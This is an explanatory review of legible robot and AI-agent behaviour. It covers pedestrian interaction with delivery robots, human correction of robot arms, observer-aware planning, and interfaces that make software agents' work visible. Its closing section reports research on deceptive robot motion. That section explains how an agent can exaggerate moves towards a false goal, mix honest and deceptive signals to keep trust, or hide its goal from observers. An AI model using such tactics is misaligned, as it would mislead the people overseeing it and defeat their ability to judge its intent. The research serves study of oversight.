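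People in Seoul also behaved differently from the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model, who walk out in front of any vehicle that is sure to stop. The people in Seoul stepped aside for small, slow robots that could hardly have hurt them. Stepping aside takes a moment, whereas letting a stream of cars go by can take a minute, so a pedestrian gains less by going ahead of a robot than by going ahead of the cars. Politeness is an unlikely explanation, because people also fiddled with the robots' antennas and opened the lids of parked ones.

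Added signals may be more useful on a robot than on a car. Pedestrians mainly need to know whether a car will stop, and early braking shows them that, while a robot in an open space could still go in several directions. But everyone nearby hears a spoken "turning left", and it could confuse people facing the robot, because its left is their right.

### Correcting a robot at work

A person who works beside a robot can often correct its movements, and she should be able to do so sooner if she can see early that its arm is heading for the wrong place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people. Each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and pushed the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it necessary.

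The researchers programmed the arm to succeed in either 75% or 25% of its attempts. Its movement was predictable, legible, or deliberately misleading, which meant that it first moved towards a hole it was not going to use. The arm's success rate affected how early people stepped in and how well they judged whether a correction was needed, but legibility had no clear effect on either.

| | Arm that succeeds in 75% of attempts | Arm that succeeds in 25% of attempts |
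|---|---|---|
| Path remaining when people stepped in (legible motion) | 16% | 4% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
| Correct movements that people interrupted | 10% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to trust a capable robot and leave it alone. They now suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one.

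The timing may explain why legibility made no difference. Legible motion shows the goal early, but most people waited until the arm had almost arrived, when the goal was already obvious. Also, in half of the planned failures the arm narrowly missed the right hole, and a movement that shows which hole the arm is heading for does not necessarily show that it will miss slightly. With only ten people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

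People who pushed the robot arm harder generally made more precise corrections, and software that learns from corrections is often designed on this assumption. Unexpectedly, the link was significantly weaker when an incompetent arm moved legibly than when it moved predictably. A robot that treats a hard push as a sign of precision would therefore learn less reliably from corrections to an incompetent arm that moves legibly.

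### Showing what an assistant believes

Liu and colleagues built an assistive arm that uses legible motion to show which object it has inferred the user wants. In simulation, they paused each trial halfway and asked participants whether the robot had understood. Participants said yes in 38% of trials with standard assistance and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on how strongly the robot exaggerated its motion. On the real arm, with two boxes 8 centimetres apart, people used the joystick 27% less, but each reach took 12% longer.

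The robot also varies how much control it takes, according to how sure it is:

movement = β × user's command + (1 − β) × robot's command

While the robot is no more than 60% sure of the goal, β stays at 0.6 and the user has most of the control. Above that, β falls as the robot becomes surer and gets closer to the object, down to a minimum of 0.2. For example, at a distance equal to 30% of the workspace, β is 0.53 when the robot is 70% sure and 0.39 when it is 90% sure. The user could in principle tell how confident the robot is from how little effect the joystick has. If she lets go, the robot takes over completely.

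The experiments show that people can see which object the robot has inferred, but not whether they can tell how sure it is, because every version shared control by the same rule and nobody asked participants about the robot's confidence. In the simulation, people found the most exaggerated motion the most intuitive, but rated it no better to work with than the moderate version, and some called it too assertive.

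Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion would reveal the mistake early, but the user might have only a fifth of the control when trying to correct it.

### Measuring legibility in use

In a laboratory, researchers can pause a robot and ask people what it will do next. For robots at work in homes and hospitals, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose a set of measures in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They keep the legibility score that gives most weight to the start of a movement, but want researchers to also report how long people take to infer the right goal and which goals they were choosing between.

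The choice of goals can determine whether a robot scores well. The worst robot in the corridor experiment drove straight for its end of the corridor, so a score based on its destination would have been high. Only a score based on which side it would pass on could have revealed the problem.

For predictability, Pagliarani and colleagues use the average log-probability of each step of the movement:

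predictability = (1/N) × log P(movement | known goal, situation)

N is the number of steps. The probability comes from people's demonstrations of the movement they expect, as Dragan had proposed earlier, rather than from an assumed cost function.

Demonstrations are laborious, so the researchers would refine the estimate using the corrections people make while the robot works. They multiply the probability of each movement by the chance that people let it continue. Suppose two ways of handing over a cup are equally likely according to the demonstrations, but people let the robot continue 90% of the time with one and 60% with the other. The estimate then shifts from 50–50 to 60–40.

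This step assumes that people who don't intervene are content with what they see, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since people let 11% of the incompetent arm's failures pass. Pagliarani and colleagues do want researchers to test the estimate with people and conditions not included in the original data, checking it against how often people are surprised and how well they anticipate the robot. They also warn that an average is not enough, because one unexplained lunge may outweigh many ordinary trials.

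Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate their proposed framework with a robot that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The patient needs to recognise where and when the handover will happen and whose turn it is to act. The researchers want the arm's movement to make most of this clear, with lights or sounds used only for anything still unclear.

A patient can pull back or refuse the cup, but people on a pavement have no way to correct a delivery robot, even one that makes everybody move aside. To detect the problem, its operator would have to count how often people hesitate, swerve or step out of the way.

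## Making an AI agent's intent readable in tasks beyond movement

People can infer a goal from a robot's detour or a car's early braking because an agent with a different goal would probably not have moved that way. The same reasoning applies to tasks without movement. The formula for legible motion can be adapted to them by replacing the path with a sequence of actions and the destination with a task. Dragan had already pointed out that her definitions apply to producing an outcome, such as pointing or waving at something, as well as to reaching a place.

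Suppose an AI agent is editing a report that several people share. It is either shortening the report (task A) or expanding it (task B). In both tasks it has to correct the spelling (step a) and update the references (b). Task A also involves cutting the introduction (x) and the conclusion (y), while task B involves adding a table (u) and an appendix (v). The agent can do the steps in any order, and a colleague who is watching thinks the two tasks equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives:

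P(task | steps so far) ∝ P(steps so far | task) × P(task)

If the colleague doesn't know which order to expect, step a is as likely to come first in task A as in task B, so after seeing it she still gives each task a 50% chance. Step x belongs only to task A, so if she sees it first, she knows the agent is doing task A.

| Order of steps | Probability of task A after each step | Legibility score |
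|---|---|---|
| a, b, x, y | 50%, 50%, 100%, 100% | 0.65 |
| a, x, b, y | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.80 |
| x, y, a, b | 100% throughout | 1.00 |

The score is the average of the four probabilities, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 so that early steps count most. All three orders take four steps, so starting with x adds no steps, whereas a robot arm has to take a longer path to be legible. Starting with x would add steps if the order mattered, for example if the agent had to redo x after finishing b. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites earlier work showing that planners can keep making a plan more legible by making it less efficient, and almost always have to balance the two.

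### Legible, explicable and predictable plans

Planning researchers use several overlapping terms for behaviour that people can interpret. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) separated three properties. A legible plan narrows down the goals the agent might have. An explicable plan matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, which is how Dragan and Srinivasa defined predictable motion. Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictable" more narrowly, for a plan whose remaining steps an observer can foresee.

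If the colleague knows that the agent is shortening the report, any of the 24 possible orders will seem reasonable to her, so all of them are explicable. But she can't tell which step comes next. She could predict it if the agent always followed a fixed order, but if that order began with a and b, someone who didn't know the task couldn't identify it until the third step.

An agent may also have good reasons for a plan that looks odd. In one of Chakraborti and colleagues' examples, a robot avoids the direct route because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. The detour looks pointless to an observer who doesn't know about the arm.

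Such mismatches are harder to avoid in tasks than in motion. A planner can usually assume that people expect short paths, but it has no equally safe assumption about how they expect an agent to edit a report. Some researchers have built models of people's expectations from ratings of an agent's behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model based on many people's ratings will suit any one person, because expectations about tasks vary so much. People may also rate what they would like the agent to do instead of what they expect it to do. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues later derived all three properties from a single model of the observer's changing beliefs, but a planner still needs accurate information about those beliefs.

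### Planning for an observer's beliefs

Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, describe a general method for choosing actions with an observer in mind. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step when the results are uncertain. Normally the agent's reward depends on its situation and its action. In observer-aware planning, it can also depend on what someone who has watched every step would now believe:

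reward = R(situation, action, observer's belief)

To calculate that belief, the planner assumes that people expect an agent to choose an action more often the better it serves the goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

β measures how rational the observer thinks the agent is. In one maze, an agent heading for goal A would have about an 8% chance of going south first, and an agent heading for goal B about a 5% chance. An observer who sees the agent go south first should therefore raise the probability of A from 50% to about 60%.

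In another example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. Unstacking the S is the quickest way to begin ARMS, but it is also a good way to begin RAMS. The most legible plan for ARMS starts by putting the R on the A, because spelling RAMS would then take more moves.

Different rewards produce different behaviour from the same planner. An agent rewarded for showing its ability may pick up an awkwardly shaped block and put it down again, possibly over and over. Miura and Zilberstein prevent this by letting the observer suspect that the agent is acting at random, and by penalising behaviour that strengthens the suspicion. With this penalty, the agent in the maze also made a smaller detour. Allowing for random behaviour partly corrects a fault in Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model, in which the observer never doubts that the robot is heading for one of the goals.

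Miura and Zilberstein proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their exact search failed to solve some small problems within 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory, but an approximate search usually found plans that were easier to interpret than the ordinary ones. They judged the plans by the observer model and left tests with people for later. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents approximations that consider only a grid of possible beliefs.

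Faria and colleagues tested legible decisions with people in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022). Their method handles actions with uncertain results, is practical to compute, and had advantages over earlier methods in several simulated scenarios. In the user study, people watched a mobile robot's actions and tried to infer its goal. A follow-up, *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), extends the method to teams. In it, an agent heading for one apple keeps well away from the others.

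In both cases, though, the agent was still moving through space, where people have a lifetime of experience in judging whether one place is on the way to another. The advice to start with step x in a shared document is based on an analogy with such experiments, because studies of software agents have mostly changed what people can see of the work, not the order in which the agent does it.

### Watching software agents work

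Giving an agent a cursor can make its work visible. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested a programming assistant that had its own cursor in the code editor. Eight participants said the assistant's presence made them more aware of what it was doing or about to do, while four found its presence distracting. Awareness differed significantly between the three versions tested. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI agent, a moving cursor also made the agent's actions easier to understand and predict, but both the cursor and humanlike timing distracted people from their own writing.

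The cursor in the writing study moved to simulate reading and editing. Such a cursor is an explicit signal, more like a light on a car's bumper than the car's braking. It could hover over a paragraph that the software had already finished processing or had never processed.

Many people don't watch an agent for long. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of what people do during short waits for an agent, eleven of the twelve participants reported switching to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media. Those who read the agent's running record of its actions occasionally caught a bug but mostly found the record illegible, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing."

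*Sidekick* (2026) describes a system for people who look away while a computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing. While the agent works in the background, Sidekick shows its status through unobtrusive cues. When the user returns, it summarises what the agent has done, and while the user watches, it speaks and displays the agent's reasoning. In a study with 30 people, users multitasked significantly better with Sidekick than with text in a chat window or in an unobtrusive display. They also followed progress and traced errors more effectively. Because Sidekick combines several features, the overall result doesn't show how much the cues and the summaries each helped.

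An agent's written reasoning may be more useful after a task than during it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people designed and ran their own prototype agents. One said that previews of the agent's clicks made it "really easy to understand", while another struggled to interpret the agent's actions as they happened. The reasoning helped most when people reviewed what the agent had done.

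Showing people a plan gives them a chance to object before the work begins. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares a spreadsheet agent that shows a plan first with one that starts editing straight away. The study recorded whether users stated each requirement unprompted, in answer to a question, after seeing the plan, or only after seeing the edits. This is a sensible way to measure how well a preview works, because a requirement is easier to meet if it comes up during planning than after the agent has changed the spreadsheet. The preview shows how the agent has interpreted the request, much as the assistive arm built by Liu and colleagues shows its prediction of which object the user wants.

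Other tests measure only how well people understand what an agent did after it has finished. For *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people used two interfaces to answer 14 or 15 questions about each recorded run of an agent. The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, what it produced, how it finished and what went wrong. Researchers could use the same recordings to test legibility by stopping them partway and asking people what the agent would do next.

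### Where the analogy with movement weakens

Software can act faster than people can watch. If each step in the shared report takes 0.2 seconds, starting with x instead of a and b reveals the task 0.4 seconds sooner, too little time for anyone to react. If each step takes a minute, the colleague has two more minutes to stop the agent. A fast agent could do x and then pause before making changes that are hard to undo. But the pause would slow the task, and participants who had switched to other work probably wouldn't notice it.

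The range of possible goals is also much wider. A pedestrian mainly wants to know whether a car will stop or drive on, but someone who has asked an agent to "improve the report" can't list everything it might do. Suppose there is a third task, C, made up of a, b, x and a new step, z. If all three tasks are equally likely, A and C are each 50% likely after x, so the agent should start with y instead. A colleague who has never thought of task C will be certain after x that the agent is doing task A, and she will be wrong half the time.

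A plan preview in words can name a goal that the reader hadn't considered, whereas the order of steps only helps her choose among the goals she already has in mind. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein extend their method to plan actions and messages together. Such a planner could in principle calculate when a message is worth the interruption.

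Finally, observers may see only the results, in which case no order of steps could make the agent's intent legible to them. The finished report looks the same whether the agent began with a or with x. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) points out that the AI tools in Google Docs and Overleaf don't show co-writers when someone is using AI, what prompt they gave it, or which text it wrote.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) describes an editor in which co-writers can see one another's AI agents and the tasks assigned to them, so they don't have to infer those tasks from the edits. The agents reply in comments. Thirty people in 14 teams used the editor on writing projects for a week. They treated each agent's profile as belonging to its creator, but treated the agents and their output as shared.

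Some observers glance at the work now and then, so they see more than the result but not every step. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the planning method to them, including a case where the observer has a 50% chance of seeing each step. If the colleague has that chance of noticing each edit, an agent that starts with x and y has a 75% chance of revealing its task by the second edit, while an agent that starts with a and b has none.

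### The same model can mislead

A planner that can calculate what observers will believe can also plan to mislead them. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, used the formula for legible motion but had the robot minimise, rather than maximise, the probability an observer would assign to its true goal. With two possible goals, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the wrong one, as a legible robot would towards the right one, and turns away late.

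Exaggerating the movement towards the wrong goal was also the trick that people thought of first. Six amateurs and a professional animator drew deceptive paths for a dot on a screen, and about two thirds of the amateurs' paths did this. In tests with several hundred online viewers, the computed path was far more misleading than a straight one, and exaggeration worked better than keeping the goal ambiguous. Exaggeration also worked with a real robot arm. Some viewers explained their mistake by the principle of rational action, since the arm's first movement would have been an inefficient way to reach the other bottle.

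Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab a bottle before the robot did. After two honest practice rounds, the robot moved in a way designed to deceive them. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. The other five had innocent explanations. Three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand. Players trusted the robot significantly less afterward but rated it a better opponent. Twelve players are too few to say much about how these reactions depend on whether people think the robot meant to deceive them.

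In a further experiment with 51 people and six rounds, exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the last. The most effective strategy was to deceive people in the first round and then choose at random between deceptive and legible motion. Players kept believing the robot because it was sometimes honest. So if an agent has something to gain from being believed, a record of honest signals does not show that its next one will be honest.

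This follows from the observer model, in which step x points to task A because an agent doing task B has no reason to take it. If some agents doing B also start with x to look as if they were doing A, the step becomes weaker evidence, just as a car's light does when cars that drive on also show it. If a quarter of the agents doing B fake it, the observer can be only 80% sure of A, and if all of them do, she learns nothing from the step. Miura and Zilberstein similarly warn that most models of how people infer goals assume the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. They add that an observer who knows the agent is trying to manipulate her may take a move towards one goal as a sign that it wants the other.

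Like a deceptive agent, a legible agent shapes the observer's beliefs, but it moves them towards the truth. The two agents' first steps can look identical. An agent's actions are therefore good evidence of its intent if it would have acted the same way unobserved, or if the observer has another reason to think its designers built it to be honest.

Some steps are harder to fake than others. The agent doing task B can cut the introduction and restore it a moment later with almost no effort. That ease makes legibility attractive in a document, but it also makes it unreliable. By contrast, a car that brakes early gives the pedestrian more time whatever it does next, and putting the R on the A makes RAMS harder to spell. An editing agent could do something similar by giving up its permission to add new sections, which would prevent it from adding the appendix.

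Hiding a goal is harder to detect than faking one. Chakraborti and colleagues describe it as the inverse of legibility, because the agent acts so that as many goals as possible stay plausible for as long as possible. In the shared report, an agent hiding its goal would do a and b first. An agent working from the top of a list might do the same, so the colleague could not tell the two apart by watching. She would have to look at something the agent doesn't control, such as the instructions its user gave it.
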